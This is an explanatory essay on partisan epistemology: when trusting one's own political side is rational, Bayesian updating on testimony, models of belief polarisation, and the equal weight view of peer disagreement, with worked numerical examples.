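# When to trust your own side more: partisan testimony and disagreement between groups

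## What it means to trust one's own side more

People tend to believe members of their own party, movement or community more readily than they believe opponents. Philosophers call this habit partisan epistemology, and they disagree about when, if ever, it is reasonable. The topic is part of social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with what people can learn from one another. Psychologists, economists and political scientists also study it, partly because it may explain how two halves of a country come to hold opposite beliefs about the same factual question.

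Suppose an American woman who votes Republican has a baby due for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which doctors give as one combined shot. On 10 August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to present plans for splitting it into three, and said that the combined vaccines might be "quite lethal". Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, replied that the order did not change the scientific evidence and that parents should keep following the recommendations of medical experts. (Both remarks are from Mogensen's *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule* (2026).) Osterholm did not mention a party, but this voter thinks of scientists who contradict a Republican president as Democrats. The president was wrong, because overwhelming evidence shows that the combined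 vaccine is safe and effective, but she has not read that evidence. She has only the word of two people who contradict each other, one of whom she regards as being on her side.

Many real voters are in something like her position. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that roughly six in ten Republicans trusted Kennedy or Trump for reliable health information, compared with three in ten or fewer Democrats and independents. But people in every party trusted their own doctor most, and in October KFF reported that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines was high across the parties.

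Democrats' trust follows the party in power too. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, covers the first year of new leadership at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that sets the childhood vaccine schedule. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34%, while the share of Republicans went from 63% to 67%. KFF, which words its question differently, finds the two parties about level on the CDC, so the size of the present gap is uncertain. But KFF also reports a significant drop among Democrats after Trump's re-election and Kennedy's confirmation. Tribal feeling may not explain the drop, because new leaders can change an agency's advice as well as its politics. In the Harvard poll, 68% of the public thought the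 leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much. The percentages don't show whether Democrats who stopped trusting the CDC were reacting to the party in charge or to the agency's advice.

### Why political belief rests on other people's word

The voter could try to settle the vaccine question herself, but she would soon be reading what other people had written about it. Philosophers call this testimony, which is anything a person or institution tells others is so, including the claims in a campaign speech or a leaflet in a doctor's waiting room. Much of what anyone knows about history, science and politics comes from testimony, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*.

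Politics makes the dependence worse because a single political question usually contains several others. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, uses the federal minimum wage as an example. To judge whether the government should raise it, a citizen needs some economics (how the increase would affect jobs and poverty), some idea of how employers would respond and how officials would implement it, and a view about how to weigh losses to some people against gains to others. Another question, such as one about carbon capture, requires a different set of knowledge.

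Woodard reconstructs an argument that runs through much of the literature. A citizen facing a political question can think it through for herself, suspend judgment, or defer, which means believing something because somebody else believes it. Hardly anyone has time to think through more than a few such questions, and those who try may do worse than those who don't, since novice researchers often grow overconfident quickly. If she suspends judgment, she still has to vote or stay at home, and either way she leaves the decision to others. Democratic debate also requires people with views. So, on this argument, she ought to defer.

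This argument seems right, with two reservations. The options are less separate than it suggests, because a person can defer in part, giving someone else's opinion some weight alongside her own, and end up fairly confident or slightly doubtful. More importantly, the argument does not settle whom she should defer to, and it gives no reason to favour a fellow Republican over an economist or a well-read neighbour. Woodard quotes the economist Anthony Downs, who wrote in 1957 that the average citizen will look for help from experts who share his political goals and have good judgment. That is sensible advice when such a person exists, but this voter's expert and ally are different people who disagree.

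### The vocabulary

Partial deference is easier to describe in terms of credence, a person's degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The voter might begin with a credence of 0.1 that the combined vaccine is more dangerous than three separate ones, rise to 0.3 after the president's remark and fall to 0.2 after the epidemiologist's. Trusting one's own side more means that the same statement changes one's credence more when an ally makes it than when an opponent does. A person can do this and still, on balance, believe the opponent on a particular occasion.

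A co-partisan is someone who belongs to, or identifies with, the same political or social group as the hearer, and an opposing partisan belongs to the rival group. Woodard counts two people as co-partisans if both would describe themselves as members of the same party. Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, also includes people who share a religion or an ideology. The wider definition is better here, since a church or a protest movement can shape belief in much the way a party does. Hearers often guess which group a speaker belongs to, as the voter did with Osterholm.

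Psychologists who study how people filter what they hear distinguish a source's competence from its benevolence. Competence is how likely the source is to know the truth, and benevolence is how far it is guided by the hearer's interests and so is unlikely to mislead them. A source can have one without the other. A car dealer may know what is wrong with the car he is selling and hide it, and an affectionate uncle may recommend a useless cure in good faith. Competence varies with the topic, so a good epidemiologist may be a poor guide to trade policy, while benevolence varies with the hearer, because a speaker may care about one audience's interests and not another's. Children already look for signs of both. Millar reviews experiments in which infants learned to ignore people whose guidance had proved unreliable, and in which children more readily accepted information from people described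 as kind or honest and from members of their own social group.

When the voter asks whether a speaker is on her side, she is asking mainly about the speaker's benevolence. One of the main points in dispute is whether the answer is also evidence about the speaker's competence.

An epistemic peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be right about a question, supposing the two of you disagree on it. To judge this, you imagine a disagreement before you look at who said what, and consider which of you would more probably be wrong. If you can't favour either, the other person is your peer on that question. The voter may regard her sister, who has read the same leaflets and has the same schooling, as a peer on vaccines but think her hopeless about money. Peerhood in this sense is a judgment about another person, and it can be mistaken.

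Motivated reasoning is handling information with an aim other than accuracy, such as staying in good standing with a group. If the voter accepts the president's remark because doubting it would feel disloyal, she is engaged in motivated reasoning. If she accepts it because she thinks he is likely to know, she isn't, however badly she has misjudged him. Van Doorn (2024), in *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information*, explains that the two are hard to tell apart in research because loyal and accuracy-seeking believers may behave identically, so a finding that Republicans believe Republicans is consistent with either motive. Millar thinks researchers should presume an accuracy motive unless they have compelling evidence against it, and that they do not yet have such evidence for beliefs in partisan misinformation. Others disagree about where the burden of proof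 lies.

### Four questions that people run together

A voter chooses which sources to consult before she hears their reports. This choice is separate from how much weight she gives those reports, although the two habits usually go together. According to Millar, conservatives and liberals hold different beliefs because they seek out different sources and also trust different people. Either can happen alone. Someone who watches a single channel may give each claim on it the right weight and still never hear the reply. Someone else may read every newspaper and give no weight to half of them. Subscribing to a rival paper might help the first person but would not help the second.

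How to respond when groups disagree is a separate question. *Social Epistemology*, a chapter of an open textbook from Rebus Community, treats believing testimony and responding to disagreement as distinct puzzles, and the voter's case shows why. While she is weighing the president's remark, she can take her own judgment for granted and question only his. Once she notices that millions of people, many of them no less informed than she is, have reached the opposite conclusion, she also has to question her own judgment and the way she and her friends picked their sources. It then matters whether she has any peers on the other side.

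The remaining question is how such habits affect a society in which everyone has them. Philosophers often study this separately from the question of whom an individual should trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* has one part on how individuals should respond to other people's assertions and opinions and another on how institutions and social systems improve or impair their members' beliefs. The two questions can have different answers. A way of trusting that serves each person tolerably well might still leave a country unable to correct a shared mistake, and stubbornness that looks foolish in one person might keep a true but unpopular idea in circulation until somebody tests it. So evidence that false beliefs spread along party lines is evidence of a social problem, but showing that any particular hearer was unreasonable takes a further argument.

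Rini (2017) relies on this separation in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*. Rini argues that some forms of partisanship in receiving testimony are consistent with individual virtue, but also that individuals cannot deal with fake news just by improving their habits, so social media platforms and other institutions have to change as well. The two claims are compatible because the first is about individual virtue and the second is about how to deal with fake news.

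### Reasonable beliefs and true ones

Suppose the voter takes her paediatrician's word on a hundred medical questions and the paediatrician is right about 95 of them. She ends up with five false beliefs, but she formed them in the same rational way as the true ones, and it would have been foolish to do anything else, given what she could know. By contrast, someone who decides by tossing a coin will often be right but deserves no credit for it. Anyone who rationally trusts a speaker can still end up with a false belief, because speakers can lie or make honest mistakes.

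A false belief picked up from a co-partisan therefore does not prove that the person reasoned badly. Millar accepts that a rational procedure can have a bad outcome in unfortunate circumstances, but denies that this describes the typical believer in partisan misinformation. Outcomes still matter, because if the voter keeps learning of more errors by the paediatrician, at some point it stops being reasonable to trust the paediatrician as much as before.

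The word "reasonable" can also mislead because it can mean merely consistent. A voter who already thinks that Republicans are reliable about vaccines and Democrats are not is being consistent when she believes Republicans and dismisses Democrats. Millar grants this, but says the harder question is whether she has good reason to think so in the first place. Consistency doesn't settle that question, since a cult member who believes the leader because he thinks the leader is infallible is consistent too.

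### The dispute in outline

Rini named partisan epistemology after the 2016 American presidential campaign, when false stories about the candidates circulated on social media, mostly among like-minded people. Rini claimed only that favouring testimony from one's own side is "not always epistemically vicious", because a person's party is some evidence of their values. The philosophers Neil Levy and Maxime Lepoutre have since defended related views. Among the critics, the psychologist Dan Kahan and the philosopher Helen De Cruz explain much partisan belief as motivated reasoning, driven by people's wish to keep their place in a group. Woodard and Millar are also critics, but their arguments don't depend on that explanation. Woodard thinks the deference people actually show to their parties is often irrational and unreliable, and Millar thinks people who believe partisan misinformation are typically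 trying to get at the truth but trusting the wrong people.

Nobody in this dispute favors the simplest answers. If people should always trust their own side more, by enough to settle the matter, the voter should take a politician's word over an epidemiologist's on measles, and presumably over an engineer's on bridges. Democrats would be following the same rule. Where the parties contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the rule gives its members no way to find out which. The rule also leaves much to chance. Woodard cites research showing that people typically acquire their party attachment early in life from parents, peers and social groups, which is an odd basis for a belief about vaccine safety.

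A rule against ever considering the speaker's side is also wrong, because hearers who follow it ignore useful information. A speaker who wants what the hearer wants has less reason to deceive them. On some questions, the speaker's side also affects whether the answer is relevant. If a voter asks which candidate would do most for families like hers, an ally who has studied the candidates may be answering the question she is asking, while an equally well-informed opponent answers by standards she rejects. Under the rule, she would have to treat their answers alike.

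The critics accept that an ally's word can deserve more weight. Millar would give a co-partisan's word somewhat more weight than another speaker's when both show the same signs of competence. Woodard agrees that deferring to co-partisans could often be permissible if people had arrived at their shared values independently and deferred for that reason. Rini limits her defence of partisan trust to particular subjects. They disagree about how much more weight an ally's word deserves, on which topics, and whether the trust that actual Republicans and Democrats place in their own side is close to that amount.

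## Turning trust in a source into a change of belief

A voter who trusts the president more than an epidemiologist still has to decide how much to change their belief when each of them speaks. Probability theory has a rule for this, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are your credence that it is true divided by your credence that it is false. A credence of 0.5 gives odds of 1, a credence of 0.8 gives odds of 4, and a credence of 0.1 gives odds of 1/9. In the other direction, the credence equals the odds divided by the odds plus one.

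The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, whose significance the British cleric Thomas Bayes first saw in the eighteenth century:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the report is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses medical tests to explain it. If a test comes up positive for 90% of people who have a disease and for 10% of people who don't, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it multiplies the odds that the patient is ill by 9. With testimony, the speaker's assertion takes the place of the positive result.

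The rule can also be used to work out how much someone trusted a source from how much she changed her mind. After the president's remark, the voter's credence that the combined vaccine is more dangerous rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Her odds rose from 1/9 to 3/7, so she gave the remark a ratio of nearly 4. After Osterholm's denial, her credence fell to 0.2 and her odds fell to 1/4, so she treated the denial as about 1.7 times as probable if the claim was false as if it was true. She probably never thought of these numbers, but her changes of mind imply them. Trusting your own side more means giving an ally's word a ratio further from 1 than you would give an opponent's.

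The old odds and the ratio are separate inputs. A report with a ratio of 4 raises a hearer's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, but from 0.01 only to about 0.04. So a person can trust a friend a good deal and still not believe the friend's story about a ghost. Likewise, two people who disagree about a claim may agree about how much a given report should count.

A single number covers both the source's competence and its benevolence, which more detailed models separate. For now, all that matters is how often the source would make the same assertion if the claim were false, not why it might be wrong.

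### Whether the source would have said it anyway

A source's statement supports a claim only if the source would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. A party spokesman who praises every budget his party produces gives no evidence that a particular budget is good, because he would have praised a bad one too. People often overlook this because it is easy to ask whether a well-informed person would say such a thing if it were true, and forget to ask whether the source would also say it if it were false.

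How much a newspaper's endorsement should change a reader's mind depends partly on how likely the paper was to make it even if the other candidate were better. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used a newspaper's ownership and its readers' politics to estimate how likely it was to endorse the Democrat for president. Their estimate for the *New York Times* in 2000 was 90%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a paper endorses the Democrat in 97% of the races where the Democrat is the better candidate and in 83% of the races where the Republican is. An endorsement of the Democrat then has a likelihood ratio of 97/83, or about 1.2, and should move an undecided reader from 50% to 54% confidence that the Democrat is better. An endorsement of the Republican has a ratio of 17/3, or nearly 6, in the Republican's favour, and should make the same reader 85% confident that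 the Republican is better. The paper is equally well informed in both cases, but it would seldom endorse the Republican if the Democrat were better.

Actual readers seem to reason roughly like this. Knight and Chiang used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 campaigns, with about 32,000 respondents, to compare the voting intentions of a paper's readers before and after it published its endorsement. They estimate that the *New York Times*'s endorsement of Gore and the *Dallas Morning News*'s endorsement of Bush, both predictable, each won over less than 1% of readers. The surprising endorsements in the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* won over about 3%. The effect got stronger when Knight and Chiang looked only at readers who called themselves moderates, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to partisan papers having no readers left to persuade. Some of their other checks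 weakened the effect, including one that allowed each paper's readers to have their own trend over the campaign. This is decent evidence that readers discount a predictable endorsement, though it can't show that they discount it by the right amount.

The same reasoning applies to people with a financial interest. Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a paper about how a layperson can choose between experts who contradict each other, cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have sponsored better drugs, so the gap does not prove bias. But a reader who can't tell how much of it is bias should be less impressed by a favourable company report than by a favourable nonprofit one, and should take an unfavourable company report very seriously.

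For partisans, this counts against their own side as often as for it. However honest and well disposed an ally is, he gives only weak evidence when he repeats the party line on a question where every ally repeats it. An opponent who breaks with his party gives strong evidence, so the Republican voter has good reason to listen if she hears a prominent Democrat say that a Democratic governor's vaccine programme has failed.

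### When a report should count for nothing, or count against the claim

If a source is equally likely to make an assertion whether the assertion is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several ways of representing such sources. In the simplest, an unreliable source answers at random, as if by tossing a coin. The party spokesman's assertion also has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he always gives the same answer.

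A ratio below 1 means that the assertion makes the claim less probable, because the source is more likely to make the assertion if the claim is false than if it is true. Merdes and colleagues call such a source anti-reliable. One of their examples is an instrument on which somebody has mixed up the ends of the scale, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. The instrument is still very useful to anyone who knows about the mistake. Similarly, a finance minister may be more likely to insist that there will be no devaluation in the weeks before one than at any other time, since in quiet months nobody asks. But to be anti-reliable, a speaker has to be connected to the truth somehow and still reliably get it wrong.

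Ordinary partisan dishonesty doesn't make a source anti-reliable, because the truth sometimes helps the source's party too. Suppose an opponent has no scruples and says whatever helps his party. If a claim helps his party, he will assert it whether or not it is true, so his assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1. Any reluctance to lie or fear of being caught raises the ratio above 1. If a claim hurts his party, he is likely to assert it only when he can't avoid it, so the ratio is well above 1. Even a voter who believes the worst about her opponents' honesty therefore has no general reason to believe the reverse of what they tell her.

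Disliking them gives her even less reason, because the ratio depends on how often the group's members assert true things and false things, not on how she feels about them. To ignore Osterholm completely, the voter has to think that he would have defended the vaccine schedule just as readily if the combined shot were harming children. To become more afraid because he defended it, she has to think that he would have defended it *more* readily in that case. Giving his denial a ratio of 1/2 would raise her probability from 0.3 to 0.46 because an epidemiologist told parents to follow medical advice. Epidemiologists' recommendations track the evidence, so this change would leave her further from the truth about the vaccine.

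She might reply that she dislikes these people because she has caught some of them lying. Then the lies are her evidence, and lying would count just as much against someone she liked.

Some people do seem to treat disliked experts as anti-reliable. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) told representative samples of Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus on climate change. A small number of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists moved away from the consensus after hearing about it. Cook and Lewandowsky's probabilistic model of the data showed that this distrust accounted for the movement, so these conservatives may have updated correctly given their distrust. The distrust itself is much harder to defend. Someone who thinks that climate scientists say whatever brings in grants has a reason to ignore the consensus, if he is right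 about them. But to become less confident that humans are warming the planet, he would need to think that scientists are more likely to agree on this if it is false than if it is true.

There is also a practical reason to be slow to go below 1. A hearer who allows for anti-reliable sources can mistake an honest one for a liar, and Merdes and colleagues point out that if systematic liars are rare, ruling them out in advance may make beliefs more accurate. They are also uneasy about the philosopher Erik Olsson's well-known model, in which a hearer's initial opinions can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. A partisan in that position would take an opponent's argument as support for her own view. It seems sensible to treat 1 as the floor for an opponent's word unless there is specific evidence for going lower, such as a record of inverted claims or a motive like the finance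 minister's.

### Two readers with the same evidence

Suppose two readers each have a credence of 0.5 that a higher minimum wage would cost jobs in their state. They read the same two articles, one in which source A asserts that it would and one in which source B denies it. Both readers think both sources know something, but the first trusts A more and the second trusts B more. An assertion multiplies a reader's odds by the likelihood ratio the reader assigns to that source, and a denial divides the odds by it.

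| | Ratio for A's assertion | Ratio for B's denial | Odds after both | Credence after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 3 | 1.5 | 1 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 | 0.67 |
| Second reader | 1.5 | 3 | 1 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 | 0.33 |

They agreed before they read anything and they disagree now, although they have the same evidence and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. If they had read only A's article, both would have become more confident, the first reaching 0.75 and the second 0.6. They move in opposite directions only when they read both articles. Another pair of reports like these would widen the gap, putting them at 0.8 and 0.2, and a third pair would put them at 0.89 and 0.11, provided that the new reports are independent of the old ones.

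Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, give a political version, in which two people hear a Democratic politician defend the prosecution of Donald Trump for election interference and a Republican politician attack it. They also tested one reason for trusting sources differently. They asked 351 British participants how likely it was that a fictional politician was guilty of a scandal, then reported that three commentators thought him guilty and three thought him innocent. In each trial they described the members of one trio as very similar in politics, background and sources of information, and the members of the other as very different. Although the testimony was the same, ratings of his guilt rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale when the similar trio thought him innocent, and fell by 8 when the similar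 trio thought him guilty. However, the experimenters told participants how similar the commentators were, and the commentators had no party, so the result does not show how partisans weigh sources when nobody tells them what to look for.

### How far differences in trust can drive people apart

Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, work out when this can happen in general. In their model a source is either reliable or a randomiser, and the hearer isn't sure which. A reliable source always tells the truth. A randomiser asserts the claim with some fixed probability, whatever the facts. Call the hearer's credence that the source is reliable *r*, and the randomiser's probability of asserting the claim *a*. If the claim is true, the hearer should expect an assertion with probability *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*. If it is false, only a randomiser would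 assert it, and the probability is (1 − *r*) × *a*. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of an assertion:

ratio = 1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*) × *a*)

Henderson and Gebharter invert the ratio, so in their paper a number below 1 raises belief. With *a* at 0.5, a source that the hearer thinks 50% likely to be reliable gets a ratio of 3, and one she thinks 20% likely to be reliable gets 1.5. Those are the numbers in the example of the two readers, so a fairly ordinary difference in trust is enough to produce them. The value of *a* matters for the same reason a newspaper's leaning does. If the hearer thinks the source 50% likely to be reliable but expects it, when unreliable, to assert the claim 90% of the time, an assertion has a ratio of only 2.1, while a denial counts 11 to 1 against the claim.

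The ratio is always above 1 for an assertion, whatever the hearer thinks of the source, so a single report can't push two people's beliefs about the claim in opposite directions. It can push apart their trust in the source, because someone who thought the claim improbable will usually trust the source less after hearing it, and someone who thought it probable will trust it more. The ratio also doesn't depend on how probable the hearer thought the claim beforehand. So in this model, two people who have the same trust in every source will move in the same direction even if they start from opposite opinions. If their trust differs, two conflicting reports can move them apart even if they start from the same opinion.

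Henderson and Gebharter illustrate this with two jurors, Alice and Bob, who hear one report that points to the defendant's guilt and one that points to innocence. Alice starts with a 0.75 probability of guilt and thinks the first source is 60% likely to be reliable and the second 40%. Bob starts at 0.25 and thinks the first source is 40% likely to be reliable and the second 60%. With *a* at 0.4, Alice rises to about 0.87 and Bob falls to about 0.20. If they swap starting opinions but keep their views of the sources, Alice rises from 0.25 to about 0.43 and Bob falls from 0.75 to about 0.70. They end up closer together, so differences in trust can reduce a disagreement as well as create one.

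Henderson and Gebharter calculate that at most a quarter of the possible combinations of trust lead to divergence. When the reports are evenly balanced and *a* is 0.5, half of the possible views about the sources raise a hearer's credence and half lower it. Two people diverge only if the one who starts with the higher credence holds a view from the first half and the other holds a view from the second, which is true of a quarter of the combinations. Divergence is rarer for other values of *a*, or when one side has more reports than the other.

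A quarter is probably too low for politics, because that figure treats every combination as equally common. Henderson and Gebharter note that people with different opinions on climate change tend to trust different news sources. If most people who already believe a claim trust the outlets that assert it, and most doubters trust the outlets that deny it, the combinations that lead to divergence will be the usual ones.

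Henderson and Gebharter admit that the model fits the most famous case of divergence badly. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each camp became more convinced of what it already believed. But the participants read both studies on similar cards and had no prior reason to trust one more than the other, and the model predicts no divergence when trust is equal. Later experiments found the effect only in some participants, which Henderson and Gebharter think we should expect if the effect depends on people happening to hold a certain combination of views. That seems fair, though the same result could occur if some participants were biased and others weren't.

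### Whether the trust was deserved

Henderson and Gebharter show that people can diverge without any bias in how they handle evidence, but people who have in fact diverged may still be biased. The model takes each person's trust as given and assumes that, at the start, it is independent of what the person believes about the claim. Many partisans may not meet that condition. If the first reader trusts source A because A usually agrees with her about the minimum wage, her opinion enters the calculation twice, first as her starting credence and again through the ratio of 3.

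Bayes' theorem doesn't determine whether 3 was the right number. She ends up at 0.67 whether she got the 3 by checking A's past forecasts about employment or from a vague sense that A is on her side. If A would say of any labour regulation that it costs jobs, her 3 is too high. The two readers can't both be right about A, since there is only one correct answer to how much more likely A is to assert such things when they are true than when they are false. They could both be unreasonable, or both reasonable if the first has mostly seen A get things right and the second has mostly seen it get things wrong.

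Henderson (2026), in *Polarization and Disagreement*, considers what happens when such people meet. In her example, you are on a jury and have concluded that the defendant is very likely guilty. Juror X, who seems just as competent and has seen the same evidence, thinks he is very likely innocent. Henderson suggests treating Juror X's opinion as one more piece of evidence, with its own weight. She thinks you should move a long way towards his view in some situations and stay roughly where you are in others. The first reader faces the same choice when she learns about the second. How far she should move depends on whether she has some reason, other than their disagreement about the minimum wage, to think the second reader is a worse judge of sources.

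## Deciding whether an opponent counts as an equal judge

The two readers of the minimum-wage articles finished with credences of 0.67 and 0.33. If they now compare credences, each could keep their own, move to 0.5 or stop somewhere in between, and the right choice depends on how good a judge each takes the other to be. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) concluded that people should move a long way towards anyone they count as an equal, but that they will seldom count a committed political opponent as one.

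Elga defines two people as epistemic peers if they would be equally likely to be wrong when they disagreed. Other philosophers tend to call two people peers if they are equally intelligent, honest, careful and well informed. On Elga's definition, a partisan can admire an opponent's intelligence and still deny that the opponent is an equal judge of politics.

Some simple probability shows what such a rating commits you to. Suppose two people answer the same yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. One is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the person with accuracy *p* is

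*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

When two people who are equally likely to be right disagree, each should be 50% confident in her own answer, whether both are excellent judges or poor ones. Someone who is right 90% of the time should lower her confidence to 69% when a person who is right 80% of the time disagrees with her, and to 86% when the other person is right only 60% of the time. If the other person is right less than half the time, the disagreement should raise her confidence.

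### Setting aside the reasoning in dispute

On Elga's equal weight view, when you learn that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right if the two of you disagreed. If you consider the other person a peer, that is 50%. If you expected to be right in 80% of such disagreements, you should be 80% confident, so the view does not give everyone's opinion equal weight, despite its name.

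"Beforehand" means before you thought the question through. If you made up your mind about the minimum wage years before you met your opponent, Elga suggests asking what you would think of her judgment now if you left out both your reasoning about the minimum wage and hers. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, asks for something similar and uses two examples to explain why. Two friends have split restaurant bills in their heads for years, and when their answers differed, a calculator has shown each of them right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. The friend who got $43 can't reason that the answer is $43 and so the other must have slipped, because the other's answer is a reason to doubt that calculation. In the second example, a listener at a school music contest thinks Kirsten played better than Aksel, and the man in the next seat thinks the opposite.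 He turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can discount his opinion because her reason for doing so, that parents overrate their children, doesn't depend on how well Aksel played.

Reasons like the one about parents are dispute-independent, meaning they do not rest on your view of the question in dispute. The first reader of the minimum-wage articles has such a reason if she knows that the second reader skimmed them, or that he owns three restaurants and pays his staff the minimum. She doesn't have one if her only objection to him is that he trusts source B, and her only objection to source B is that it is wrong about the minimum wage.

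Elga lets you consider the circumstances of a disagreement when judging who is right. Suppose you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend calculates it as $280. Beforehand, you would have expected that if a friend's answer seemed insane to you, the friend had probably made the mistake, so you can stay confident in yours. But if your answer seems just as insane to her, and she has been right in half of such disputes, you should be only 50% confident. Political opponents are often in a similar position, since each finds the other's view absurd and knows the other feels the same. A strong sense that your opponents are being ridiculous is therefore weak evidence that they really are.

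### Rivals to the equal weight view

Elga admits that his view looks unattractive at first. Anyone with thoughtful friends on both sides of a political question would apparently have to give up having an opinion on it, which he calls the problem of spinelessness. Similarly, someone with 99 peers would have to count her own careful thinking as one voice in a hundred.

Two other views avoid these results. On the extra weight view, you may favour your own judgment somewhat because it is yours, so a peer's disagreement should move you toward their view, but less than halfway. On the right-reasons view, which Elga takes from earlier work by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, how you should respond depends on who judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports your conclusion and you saw that it did, you may keep that conclusion, and your peer should adopt it.

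Partisans behave much as the extra weight view recommends, so Elga's argument against that view applies to them too. Suppose you and a friend judge a series of horse races from the same spot. You start out thinking you are equally good judges, and nobody ever tells you which horse won. Suppose also that whenever you disagree, you may be 70% confident that you were right. After 20 disagreements, you should expect to have been right in 14 and your friend in 6. If the races are independent, you should be about 95% sure that you were right more often than your friend, with a 3% chance of a tie and a 2% chance that your friend did better. You would have come to think you were the better judge without checking a single result, just by assuming in each disagreement that you were probably right. Elga calls this bootstrapping and thinks it absurd. He concludes that 70% is too high, and that without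 some earlier reason to rate yourself above your friend, the figure has to be 50%.

The argument works against anyone who ranks the two parties by how often the other party disagrees with her own. If a Republican notices Democrats making 20 claims she thinks are false, she can't count them as 20 Democratic errors unless she has checked some of them by a method that doesn't just rely on her own opinion.

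Repeated disagreement can still teach her something. *The Problem of Peer Demotion, Revisited and Resolved* (2021) accepts Elga's point that disagreement is no evidence that you are the one who is right, but adds that enough of it can make it unreasonable to keep believing that you and the other person are equally reliable. For example, two people who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, should disagree on about 32% of yes-or-no questions. Over a long series, two equally reliable people with independent mistakes should not disagree on more than half. So if the friends disagree about 60% of the races, either one of them is the better judge or their mistakes are not independent. The count doesn't show which of them is better. With partisans the mistakes may well be connected, since two people who always repeated opposite party lines could each be right half the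 time while disagreeing every time.

### How much the original evidence should count

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view discards the evidence that the two people were arguing about. Suppose you and I study the same evidence on some hypothesis. You give it a credence of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and I give it 0.8. If we split the difference, we both end up at 0.5, and we would do so whatever the evidence was. Kelly finds it strange that my mistaken credence should move you as far as your correct one moves me.

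He also describes two people who agree. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one of them has carelessly reached 0.7 and the other 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of them, although neither has a good argument for it and they reached it only by averaging two mistakes. This example seems to me the more worrying one for politics, because co-partisans often compare notes.

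Kelly defends the Total Evidence View, on which a reasonable credence depends both on the original evidence and on what peers make of it. Even a person who is right therefore can't ignore everyone else. He imagines a mathematician who proves a long-standing conjecture, checks the proof and becomes almost certain of the result. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each of them, working alone, wrongly tells her that the proof is unsound. She should then be less confident than when she finished it, even though the proof is good, because people who reason correctly still have grounds to worry that they haven't.

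This view also gives Kelly an answer to the bootstrapping argument. He holds that you should be confident in the cases where you judged the evidence well and think that your friend was probably right in the others, rather than being 70% confident in every disagreement. Someone who has judged the evidence better many times can then reasonably conclude that she is the better judge. Kelly gives the example of a classmate who seems sensible in the first week of a seminar but then defends his views with flimsy arguments week after week. By the end of term you no longer think of him as a peer. Kelly says that this is reasonable if his arguments really were flimsy, and unreasonable if you were too dogmatic to see their merits.

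But a dogmatic student and a perceptive one would feel the same way about the classmate, as Kelly acknowledges, so his view is hard to use as advice. A Republican and a Democrat who each believe they have judged the evidence better will each apply it in their own favour. Kelly may be right about which of them is reasonable, but a partisan who wants to find out whether she is the dogmatic one needs a check that doesn't rely on the judgment she is worried about, and reasons independent of the dispute provide one. Even *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* concedes something to Kelly, since it defends equal weight fully for people who judged their evidence correctly but only tentatively for people who didn't.

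### Ann and Beth

Elga answers the problem of spinelessness by arguing that political opponents are rarely peers in his sense. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so even when she sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be mistaken if they disagree about it. Beth is therefore not her peer on abortion, and the equal weight view does not require Ann to meet her halfway.

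Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose Ann and Beth have discussed ten linked questions and disagree on eight, while Ann and Carol disagree on only one. Ann is 80% confident of each of her own answers, so she should expect Carol to be right on 7.4 of the ten questions and Beth on only 3.2. Suppose she also expects each friend to do about as well on abortion, and thinks that everybody's mistakes are independent. Then, by the formula for disagreement, her confidence in her view on abortion should drop from 80% to about 58% if Carol disagrees with her, but rise to about 89% if Beth does.

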